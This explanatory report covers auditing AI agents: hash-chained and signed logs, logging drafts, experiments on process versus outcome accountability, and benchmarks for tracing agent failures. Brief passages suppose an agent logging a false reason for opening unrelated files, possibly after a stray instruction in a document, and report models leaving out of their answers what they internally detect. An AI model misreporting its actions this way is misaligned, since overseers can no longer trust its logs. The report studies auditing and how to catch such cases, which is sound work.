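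They concede that the proposition is "not a deep result", and it is narrower than it may sound. It assumes that the auditor needs every listed field in every case. If the policy required approval only above €1,000, the amount alone would show that the €190 payment complied. The proposition also concerns only the log, so an email from the claims manager could still show that she approved a payment. Finally, it applies only to rules that software can check mechanically. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgement about what identifies someone, even if every field is complete.

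The framework as a whole is also largely untested. Nian and colleagues have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. They count a system as auditable if it reaches thresholds on measures of the five dimensions, but they give no guidance on where to set them.

### Altered records and deleted endings

A hash chain makes many edits to a log detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

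The chain gives each record a hash that depends on everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous record, and H is the hash function. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash.

Suppose an employee of the insurer wants to hide that nobody approved the €190 payment, so they change "none" in record 4 to the claims manager's name. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

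| Record | Hash stored in the log | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | a90b | a90b |
| 3 | 52f4 | 52f4 |
| 4 (altered) | e13d | 08b7 |
| 5 | 6ac2 | c95f |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at record 4. If the employee also replaces the stored hash of record 4 with 08b7, the mismatch moves to record 5, whose hash depends on record 4's. The employee can replace that hash too, and the log then ends in c95f and passes every check, because the formula uses no secret and anyone with access to the whole file can recalculate the hashes. An auditor can detect the alteration only if someone outside the employee's control has kept the original final hash, 6ac2.

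Deleting the end of a log is even easier. Suppose the insurer's agent opens the 40 unrelated files after sending the email, which adds records 6 to 45 to the log. The employee can delete those 40 records without recalculating any hashes, because no hash depends on a later record. Records 1 to 5 still satisfy the formula, so the auditor sees what looks like an intact log of a run that ended with an email.

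Sharif addresses this with a closing record, which contains a hash of the whole run and may also include the number of records. The proposal recommends a closing record but does not require one, because an agent may crash before writing it. If that happens, monitoring software should add a substitute that marks the run as a crash. The employee could therefore delete the closing record along with the 40 file reads and leave what looks like a crash, or write a new closing record for the shorter log. Sharif recommends storing the final hash in a separate system where users can add entries but not change or delete them.

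An outside witness, such as a timestamping service, a regulator or a public register, does this job if it is independent of the insurer. It needs only the hash, not the customer's data. If the insurer sends the witness h_45 when the run ends, a log that stops at record 5 will not match. But if the insurer sends hashes only at midnight, it can rewrite that day's runs until then.

The recording system calculates a signature from the record with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A database administrator without the private key cannot rewrite the log, because the new records would need new signatures. But the owner of the key still can, and signatures do not reveal that records were deleted from the end of the log, since the signatures on records 1 to 5 remain valid. The hash in the witness's files reveals both kinds of change. The signature prevents the insurer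 from denying that it wrote the record, which the hash alone would not prove.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz combine the two in a transparency log, an append-only register that accepts signed records and issues receipts. Once the log issues a receipt, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed in that form at that time, and every auditor sees the same history.

Nian and colleagues rate integrity on a scale that runs from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures. The top level does not mention a witness, so a log could reach it and still lose its final entries unless its storage also prevents deletion. Signing a log later does not fix this, because the signature cannot show whether anyone changed the log before then.

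### Who should write the record

None of these techniques makes a record true. If the insurer's agent writes in its own log that it opened one file when it opened 41, the hash chain will protect the false entry. An agent that keeps its own log can omit or falsify entries, and a fault that causes a bad action may also corrupt the record of it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that self-recording is useful for monitoring, but say it cannot by itself give an outside party proof that the agent cannot deny.

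One alternative is a gateway, a program through which all the agent's requests must pass. It can record what the agent sent and block forbidden requests. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a gateway that members of their group built. Aegis works with 14 frameworks for building agents, adds only milliseconds to each call, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the tool, arguments, output, time and decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it records only the agent that made the call, not the full chain of delegation behind it, so a gateway still needs something like the nested tokens.

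The other option is for the receiving service to keep the record. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want services to record the request as it arrived, rather than as the agent reported it. For the 40 files, the policy database's own log would include all 41 reads, even if the agent had a direct connection that bypassed the gateway.

Sharif also prefers independent recording, at least for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, arguing that a separate recording component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". But the company that runs the component may have such an incentive. If the insurer operates the gateway, it still benefits from recording an approval that nobody gave. A record at the payment service is better evidence against the insurer because another company controls it.

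The receiving company may have a reason to alter a record, as the vendor does for the misread receipt, so it is safest for both companies to keep matching records. If the vendor's agent signs its reply, the insurer can prove that the vendor reported €190, even if the vendor later claims it reported €1,900. The vendor needs similar protection in case the insurer later produces a clearer photograph. For example, a signed request that includes the photograph's hash would let the vendor prove which picture the insurer sent.

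What a record proves also depends on when the gateway writes it. A log entry written after a payment can show that the payment happened, but not that anyone checked it beforehand. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires two linked records for each payment: one written before it, with the authorisation decision, and one written after it, with the result. A field in the format states whether a record was written before or after the payment. A dishonest operator could falsify that field, so it needs support from an outside timestamp, which the format allows but does not require.

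### The state of the standards

No finished standard covers all of this.

| Document | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| W3C | Identifiers that pass between services | Finished web standard |
| OAuth token exchange | The person and software behind a request | Published IETF standard |
| OpenTelemetry | Names for agent and tool records | In development |
| Sharif | Log format with hash chain | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 |
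| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Overall design for auditing across companies | Individual draft, expires 19 November 2026 |

The last two are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. Neither is an IETF standard, and the IETF does not endorse drafts by publishing them on its website. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months unless their authors renew them, and the IETF says people should cite them only as work in progress. Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI labels his draft as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's tracker listed the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission with no assigned route to publication. Mirja Kuehlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT intend their draft only to be informational.

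The OpenTelemetry conventions have wider backing but are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. An earlier version renamed the field that identifies the AI provider, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tools not to switch to the new names by default, so an insurer and its vendor could both follow the conventions and still use different names for the same fact.

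Sharif's format is more detailed but would not settle the insurance case on its own. Its 12 compulsory fields include the agent, the time and the previous record's hash, but not an approver or the person the agent acts for. To protect privacy, it stores hashes of a tool's arguments and response instead of the contents. An auditor could not read the €190 from the log alone, so a rule about payments above €1,000 would be undecidable for the reason Nian and colleagues give. The insurer would have to keep the contents in a separate system and could use the hashes to show that nobody had changed them.

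For now, the insurer and the vendor would have to agree in their contract which identifiers to exchange, which fields to keep and who may see them. Even then, each would hold only part of the trace. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several companies could reach a joint audit verdict without giving any one of them the complete record.

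## Experiments on people judged by process or by outcome

A record that traces the €190 to the vendor's agent can also show how people did their jobs, such as whether a claims manager checked the payment. Psychologists call it process accountability when her employer asks her to justify how she checks payments, and outcome accountability when the employer judges her only on how many payments turn out wrong. Experiments on how each affects people's judgement have had mixed results.

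### Early evidence for process accountability

The early findings mostly favoured process accountability. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to estimate probabilities concerning other people's attitudes. Those who had to answer for their procedure gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Outcome accountability made estimates vary more for reasons unrelated to the right answer. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. Their paper lacks the averages and standard deviations needed to calculate the size of the effect.

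An older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) suggests where such noise might come from. Participants guessed from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The experimenters gave them a simple rule (guess "honours" if at least two grades are As) and told them it would be right 70% of the time. Participants rewarded for accuracy departed from the rule more often than a control group and did worse, apparently because they were looking for a better rule.

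*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews this literature and lists other benefits of process accountability. People search for information more thoroughly, for example, and are less likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already spent.

### Simple and complex tasks

*The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011), by Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga, challenged the view that process accountability is always better than outcome accountability. De Langhe's dissertation, *Contingencies* (2011), describes the paper's three experiments in detail.

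Students learned to predict how popular invented mobile phones would be with elderly customers. In the first experiment, the phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. After each of 120 predictions, the computer showed the phone's actual popularity. The experimenters told some students that they would have to explain in an interview how they had made their predictions, and told the others that only accuracy would count. All the students agreed to let instructors and other participants see their evaluation scores.

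In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount to the phone's popularity:

P = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

Here a, b and c each equal 1 or 0, depending on the phone's features. In the complex version, the effect of one feature depended on the others:

Q = 7 − ⅔(P − 4)²

Feature a always adds 3 points in the simple version. In the complex version, it raises popularity from 1 to 7 if the phone has neither b nor c, but lowers it from 7 to 1 if the phone has both. (The experimenters also added a small random amount to each score.)

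The table compares the average prediction errors. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The values of d are approximate, calculated from the averages and test results in the dissertation.

| Experiment | Students | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | Error about 0.2 points lower under process accountability, on an 8-point scale (d ≈ 0.7) | No significant difference |
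| 2 | 87 | Error of 2.46 under process and 2.73 under outcome accountability, on a 10-point scale (d ≈ 0.6) | No significant difference |
| 3 | 86 | Error of 1.38 under process and 1.71 under outcome accountability, on a 10-point scale (d ≈ 0.6) | Not tested |

The advantage in the simple task is consistent and fairly large. The result for the complex task is less certain. Only 68 students did it in the first experiment and 44 in the second, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

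De Langhe explains the pattern by distinguishing two ways to predict a phone's popularity. A student can work out what each feature contributes and add up the contributions, or remember similar phones and how popular they were. Adding up works only in the simple task, and process accountability seems to encourage it. In the third experiment, the researchers fitted mathematical models of both strategies to each student's predictions. Among students who did not much enjoy analytical thinking, those under process accountability relied more on adding up than those under outcome accountability. The two groups did not differ in how much they relied on memory. In the second experiment, process accountability helped students with low scores on a reasoning test but made no difference to those with high scores.

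In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017), Janina Hoffmann and colleagues did not find the benefit even in a simple task. They ran one experiment with a complex task and another with a simple one, and asked people to justify their judgements in randomly selected trials. Having to justify a judgement lowered people's confidence in it but did not change their accuracy or strategy. The random selection matters for the claims manager because an employer is more likely to ask her about a random sample of payments than about every one.

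### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The students in de Langhe's experiments did a task based on a fixed formula in a single session. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues studied a less predictable task over a longer period. Their experiment had 1,850 participants, most of them highly educated Americans, and was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. For ten months from August 2014, participants estimated the probabilities of political events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a given date. They could update each forecast until its question closed.

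For the main comparison, the researchers gave everyone the same training and then randomly assigned them to three groups. The outcome group received scores for accuracy alone. The process group received monthly scores for how they worked. Half of each score came from recorded behaviour, including how often they updated forecasts and how many news links they opened, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

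The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast's probabilities, so a lower score is better. If someone gives one of two possible results a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A forecast of 50% for each result scores 0.5.

| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast |
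|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, but the effect was small (d = 0.23). On questions with two possible answers, this is roughly the difference between always giving the correct answer a 59% chance and always giving it a 63% chance. The effect was weaker for individuals than for the groups' averages, and it was not significant on one of two measures of individual accuracy. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate after that.

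Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading comments from the process group. Across comments from all groups, 85% of such changes made the forecast more accurate. The hybrid group kept most of this advantage, and its members' individual accuracy did not differ detectably from the outcome group's.

Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters with outcome accountability did much better than forecasters with none, scoring 0.28 against 0.41 (lower is better). This is weaker evidence because the groups were not well matched, and the group without accountability received no feedback on its results. The difference in feedback alone could explain some of the gap.

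### Why the results conflict

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments to try to resolve the conflicting findings. They found no significant overall difference between process and outcome accountability. The standardised effect was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03), and negative values favour outcome accountability. When they separated the tasks by complexity, process accountability had a large advantage in the three simple tasks (0.96) and outcome accountability had a moderate advantage in the six complex tasks (−0.48).

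That would be a useful rule for employers, but the evidence for it is shaky. Results still varied widely within each set of tasks, and chance explains little of the variation. None of the "complex" tasks scored above 1 out of 3 on any of three dimensions of complexity. Sharon and colleagues also count an experiment by de Langhe as complex. It had 87 participants, the same number as the second phone experiment, which included both versions of the task and found no advantage for outcome accountability in either. The list of experiments also appears to contain errors. Its group sizes add up to 1,362 people, although the paper gives a total of 1,080, and one comparison has 80 people under outcome accountability and nobody under process accountability.

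Patil and colleagues offer explanations that depend less on complexity. In most laboratory studies, participants under process accountability did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure. People in that position tend to think carefully because they need a justification that would satisfy almost anyone. Organisations usually have established procedures, and staff can defend themselves by following them, even when the procedures are poor. The tournament was closer to an organisation because it had published guidelines, although these left forecasters a lot of discretion.

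The experiments may also have treated the two groups with different levels of respect. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that someone values their views. Those under outcome accountability often received only a score or a bonus. Patil and colleagues suspect some of the benefit came from this difference. De Langhe's third experiment is some evidence against this, at least for the phone task, because the two groups reported caring equally about their evaluation.

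Their review overstates the case for outcome accountability at one point. It says de Langhe's team found that outcome accountability improved performance on complex tasks, but the team's experiments showed no significant difference.

Differences in feedback probably explain part of the tournament result. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened in each case but did not receive detailed accuracy scores until the season was over. The researchers compared the groups on accuracy, though only the outcome and hybrid groups had been receiving scores on it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of process accountability, with more precise feedback, might have done better.

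### Applying the results to AI agents

The findings are most relevant to people who supervise agents. If the claims manager only compares each payment with the receipt, her task resembles the simple phone task, and asking her to explain how she checks payments may well reduce her mistakes. Detecting fraud is more like the complex phone task. A new policy and an expensive laptop may each be unremarkable alone but suspicious together, and the phone experiments give no reason to expect that process accountability would help her notice the combination.

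Her task also changes when the vendor updates its agent and new kinds of error appear. The tournament suggests that outcome accountability helps people adapt to change, but forecasters eventually learned the answer to every question. If only 10% of underpaid customers complain, as in the earlier calculation, she never learns about most of the errors she missed. Someone would have to recheck a sample of payments before she could learn much from outcome accountability. Judging her on both her checks and her results seems most promising, since the tournament's hybrid group lost little accuracy and shared knowledge well. However, that was only one experiment, on a different task.

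In these experiments, process accountability meant that participants expected a person to evaluate how they had worked, so a log that nobody reads would probably not have the same effect. Of the experiments, the tournament came closest to judging people by logged steps. Its designers scored some forecasters on results and others on behaviours that had been associated with accuracy in the three previous seasons, yet those scored on behaviours were less accurate. Deliberate gaming is an unlikely explanation, because the forecasters did not know exactly which behaviours counted.

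Managers may also choose an accountability system for reasons other than its effectiveness. Patil and colleagues describe research by Tetlock and others (2013) in which managers preferred outcome accountability for people they distrusted. American liberals favoured it for corporate personnel managers, and conservatives favoured it for public school teachers. When participants learned that members of a group had cheated by manipulating their results, those who trusted the group blamed the system, while those who distrusted the group wanted a stricter system. Views on how to hold AI companies accountable could easily depend on trust in the same way.

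No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared process and outcome accountability among people who supervise AI. Researchers could test this directly by having claims staff review the same set of payments made by an AI agent. Some staff would expect to explain how they checked the payments, and others would expect to be scored on the errors they missed.

The experiments are less informative about companies because their participants were individuals, mostly students and volunteers. A company's response to liability also depends on its budgets, contracts and insurance.

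These experiments on people do not show how an AI agent would behave. The effects depend on people expecting someone to judge them, and on what they do to look competent or avoid blame. A model might act differently if told in its instructions that someone would inspect its log, but only tests on models could establish that. The case for logging an agent's steps does not depend on such an effect, because an investigator can use the log to find out what happened.

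## Experiments on finding the responsible step in a log

An investigator who has all five records of the insurance run can find the misread receipt in a minute, because €1,900 in one record becomes €190 in another. But a run of a hundred steps may contain several mistakes, and there may be no figure that visibly changes. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well readers can use the log of a failed run to identify the step that caused the failure. The readers are mostly AI models, because people take a long time to do this.

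### What counts as the responsible step

A common definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause. In their notation, Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ^(i,t) is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

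Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

Step 3 of the insurance run is decisive, because the insurer's agent would have paid €1,900 if the vendor's agent had read €1,900. Step 4 is also decisive if paying without comparing the two figures was a mistake, since an agent that compared them would have stopped. Under the definition, step 3 is the responsible step because it came first. Identifying the first error is useful to someone repairing the system, but making that error does not make the vendor more responsible than the insurer, which had the last chance to catch it.

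The definition has a problem when two mistakes are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the insurer pays the receipt total up to any limit in the policy. At step 2, the insurer's agent opens an expired version of the policy that caps electronics at €500. The current version covers the laptop in full. At step 3, the vendor's agent reads €190 as before.

| Step corrected | Policy limit | Receipt total | Payment |
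|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €500 | €190 | €190 |
| Step 2 only | Full cover | €190 | €190 |
| Step 3 only | €500 | €1,900 | €500 |
| Both | Full cover | €1,900 | €1,900 |

Correcting either step alone still leaves the claimant underpaid. Neither mistake is decisive, so the failure has no cause.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this result because their definition also corrects the later actions. Correcting step 2 therefore also corrects the reading at step 3, so the claimant gets her €1,900 and step 2 counts as the cause. The insurer's agent takes all the blame, although the vendor's misreading would have produced the same €190 on its own. The verdict also depends on the order of the two steps, which could have been reversed because neither uses the other's result. If the agent had sent off the receipt first, the vendor would take all the blame.

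Taken literally, the adjusted definition includes even harmless mistakes. If the expired policy had capped electronics at €5,000, opening it would not have changed the payment. But opening it would still be the earliest mistake, and correcting that step and everything after it would produce a success.

The records already contain both mistakes, so a more complete log would not help. An investigator would do better to report both, and the effect of correcting each, than to choose one.

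### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 systems in which several agents work together on real-world questions. A program assembled nearly all of these systems, and their runs last at most ten steps. The longer logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose runs last 5 to 130 steps.

Three experts labelled 184 failures with the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the benchmark's correct answers are the experts' agreed opinions about what correcting a step would have achieved.

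The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tried three methods. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time until it saw a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The figures below are averages over short and long logs, and over tests in which the model was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

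| Method | Responsible agent found | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases, less than three percentage points better than guessing. Agents are easier to identify than steps because there are fewer of them, and a reader who picks the wrong step may still pick the right agent.

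The methods did better when their results were added up across the Magentic-One logs, with all three correctly identifying the agent that caused the most failures. This could help a developer decide which agent to work on first, but it would not establish who caused a particular customer's loss.

TRAIL, a second benchmark from 2025, consists of traces in which people have marked the errors. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that models that can take in very long texts performed poorly at locating those errors too.

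### Progress by 2026

Newer models do much better on Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* by simply asking for the responsible step.

| | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best GPT-4o result, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best result of Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

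Accuracy has roughly doubled on short logs and more than quadrupled on long ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues tested only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Claude Opus 4.8's 39.3% on the long logs would then mean it found the step in 11 of them, while Claude Opus 5 found it in 10. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels.

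In Zheng and colleagues' tests on the long logs, the commercial models found between 25% and 39% of the responsible steps, and the much smaller models found at most 11%. They describe this as only a modest advantage, but the gap seems larger than that.

Even so, the best model picks the wrong step in almost half of the short logs and most of the long ones. An insurer could use such a model to decide which records a person should read first, but could hardly charge its vendor for a misread receipt based on the model's answer alone.

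The scores may also overstate how well some methods work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines omissions, failures in which an agent leaves something undone, such as by giving up before it has finished a task. In one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 96% of the time. The paper therefore compares each method with the best of three fixed guesses: the first, middle or last step. When the researchers told an AI judge that the decisive step of an omission is the point at which the agent gives up, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of logs and 31% on another. Most of its earlier errors came from defining "decisive" differently, so differing definitions may explain part of the poor performance on these benchmarks.

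A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, relies less on expert opinion because its designers know which error changed each result. *ReCast* (2026) reports that they took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. The benchmark contains 12,326 such failures. But inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own, and starting from successful runs excludes cases like the insurance run, where either of two mistakes was enough to cause the failure.

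### Why long logs are harder

Suppose a reader judges whether each step is sound, and each judgement independently has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance of judging all n steps correctly is then 0.95^n.

| Steps in the run | Chance of judging every step correctly |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 9 | 63% |
| 29 | 23% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 130 | 0.1% |

The rows for 9 and 29 steps use the average lengths that Zheng and colleagues give for the short and long logs in Who&When. In a 50-step run with one mistake, this reader would wrongly flag two or three of the 49 correct steps on average. To have a 90% chance of judging all 50 steps correctly, the reader would need 99.8% accuracy on each step.

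The calculation treats the judgments of different steps as independent, which is a simplification. A reader who misunderstands the task will probably misjudge many steps together. Naming one step also does not require judging all the others correctly. The calculation does fit the method that reads one step at a time, because that method stops at the first step the judge calls a mistake. If the mistake is at step 25, a judge that is right 95% of the time has about a 28% chance of judging the 24 sound steps correctly and then recognising the mistake.

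Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as logs grew longer, most sharply for this method. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the responsible steps. Reading the whole log at once identified the exact step in about 4% of the Magentic-One cases and came within five steps of it in 43.1%. A person checking that range would have at most 11 steps to read rather than 130, but the mistake would be outside it more than half the time.

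Removing irrelevant material before the judge reads the log also helps. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such a filter raised the best method's step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, to 50.0%. *DeFA* (2026) works out which earlier steps each step used information from and follows an error along those links. The paper reports gains on both Who&When and Who&When Pro, but notes that a missing or mistaken link can mislead the method, especially in long runs. The links are partly a model's guesses, and a log that recorded parent steps would supply many of them directly.

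### Answering an auditor's question

An auditor's question is often narrower than "what went wrong?" and may arise even when nothing went wrong. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single action and a question about it. The task is to find where in the log the answer originates and which steps carried it forward.

An action can trace back to different steps depending on the question. For the payment at step 4 of the insurance run, "Where did the €190 come from?" leads to the vendor's reply at step 3, while "Why was this claim payable?" leads to the policy check at step 2. Asking for a single responsible step would force a choice between them.

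Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs. The questions cover the policy behind an action, the origin of a value the agent used, the spread of an error and the source of unsafe behaviour. An AI model proposed the answers and people checked them.

The system uses three small models, none of which ran the agent. Each model compares the agent's real action with an alternative that leaves out the detail in question, such as a payment of an unspecified amount. It then ranks the parts of the log by how strongly they affect its preference between the two actions and by how closely they match the question. If all three models rank the same part first, the system returns that part. Otherwise, another model chooses from their top candidates.

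On 1,041 test questions, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models. Both recovered the exact set of intermediate steps in only about 30% of cases, which matters to an auditor who has to show how a wrong figure reached a payment. When Liu and colleagues tried their method on Who&When, it found the responsible step in 23.8% of short logs and 15.5% of long ones, well below the rates for the newer commercial models in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

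Each question in the benchmark has exactly one correct source, so these results do not cover joint causes either. Liu and colleagues also caution that their method traces evidence in the visible log and does not establish what caused the action inside the model or assign responsibility to individuals.

### What the log leaves out

A reader cannot find a mistake that the log does not record. Shah and Kathrotia studied mistakes made by the harness, the software that runs a model's tools and controls what text the model receives. When a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace the early part with a summary. If the claims manager had told the agent to ask her before paying less than the amount claimed, the summary might omit that instruction. A log of tool calls would show the €190 payment but not the lost instruction.

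Shah and Kathrotia record the input and output each time the harness moves information, for instance into the agent's memory or to a sub-agent. They inserted faults into 120 runs and compared how often the faults could be traced to the right step using different records.

| Record | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Basic operation records in OpenTelemetry's format | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
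| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
| Full records without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
| Full records without approvals and links to saved states | 65.0% |
| Full records without details of what a summary changed | 83.3% |

The 98.3% is less impressive than it looks because Shah and Kathrotia designed the record and also chose the faults, which occur at the points their software watches. They also used controlled runs rather than live agents. The figure is not comparable with the Who&When scores, because Shah and Kathrotia's program follows recorded links backwards instead of reading a log and forming a judgement.

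The lower rows show that removing the links between inputs and outputs lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, more than removing any other group of fields. This further supports recording what each step relied on, although the size of the effect depends on the mix of faults.

### Checking the answer with a rerun

Applying the decisive-step definition requires knowing what would have happened if one step had been different. An investigator can only infer this from a log but can test it with a rerun. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the environment before blaming an agent, because a broken component or a wrong permission can make a correct action look faulty. The method is to repeat the run with one controlled change and see whether the failure persists.

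The insurer could send the same photograph to a different receipt reader. If that one also reads €190, the photograph is probably the cause of the error. If it reads €1,900, the vendor's agent is the more likely cause. An agent may behave differently each time, so one rerun is seldom enough. To rerun the step, the insurer must have kept the photograph and the agent's settings, and it should use a test account so that it doesn't pay the claim again.

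*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that when the evidence fits several causes equally well, the correct verdict is "unresolved". Benchmarks that require a method to name one step for every log give no credit for that answer, so a method that scores well on them may assign blame too readily.

### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes no log is available, for example when an employee pastes an agent's text into a report and the link to the agent's records is lost. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a way for several agents to mark their text as they write it.

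A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from likely candidates. In this method, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choices. An auditor with a register of the keys scores short stretches of the finished text against each key and looks for the points where the best match changes. Shifting the choices did not measurably reduce accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

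In texts written by four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were given only the text, attributed less than a third correctly.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the marks, which show who wrote a passage, also help find who caused a failure. They removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, used the marks to restore them, and asked a model which agent was responsible. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on how it read the log. It was right in at most 4.2% of cases without the marks and in 33% to 54% when the names were left intact.

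Nian, Cao and colleagues call the result "usable attribution", which seems generous. Their baseline scores for intact logs are the same as those Zhang and colleagues reported for the short logs, where picking an agent at random was right 29.1% of the time. An auditor with the register already has a list of candidates, so guessing from it might have worked at least as well.

The method also requires every agent to have used its key when writing the text. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and the researchers did not test the method against anyone trying to remove or forge them. Nian and colleagues, who cite these experiments in their case for auditability, accept that this kind of recovery cannot check compliance with a policy or repair an altered record. It recovers the order of passages in the final text, but not the messages that agents sent one another. For the insurer, it might show which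 agent wrote the email to the claimant, but it could not trace the 40 file reads, which left no text to examine.

### Recorded reasons

A log can show which step an agent took without showing why. The agent's recorded reasoning may not show why either. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what influences an action and what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Suppose the insurer's agent wrote that it opened the 40 unrelated files to look for duplicate claims. That might be a good justification, but a stray instruction in a document could have prompted the agent to open them.

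Some indirect evidence also suggests that a model's text can omit information the model has processed. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of small models while the models read Who&When logs. One of these models, Qwen 7B, correctly named the responsible step in 14.3% of short logs when asked in the most effective way, while a probe of its internal activity identified the step in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

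The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which were trained on labelled logs and could have learned where the labels usually fall. The model answered without that training. Zheng and colleagues also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the step and the parts that produced its answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short logs to 30.2%, which suggests that the model had at least some of the information missing from its written answers. However, these models were judging other agents' runs, and an agent's account of its own actions may be either more or less complete.

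An investigator can still use the agent's stated reason as a lead. If the agent says it was looking for duplicate claims, the log should show whether any later step used the contents of the 40 files. The insurer can then rerun the claim several times with the duplicate check switched off. If the agent keeps opening the files, the reason it gave was incomplete or false.

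## Tests that compare final results with what the agent did

The experiments on finding a faulty step start with a failed run. Most tests of AI agents give a passing run full marks without anyone reading its log. Several research groups have read the logs of passing runs and found broken rules in many of them, although the number depends heavily on what they count as a rule.

### How an outcome check works

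A benchmark for agents is a set of tasks with a method of scoring them. Most benchmarks use an outcome check, in which a script inspects the agent's final result and marks it as a pass or a fail. For a programming task, the script runs the agent's code against a suite of tests. For a customer-service task, it compares the final state of a database with the state the designers expected.

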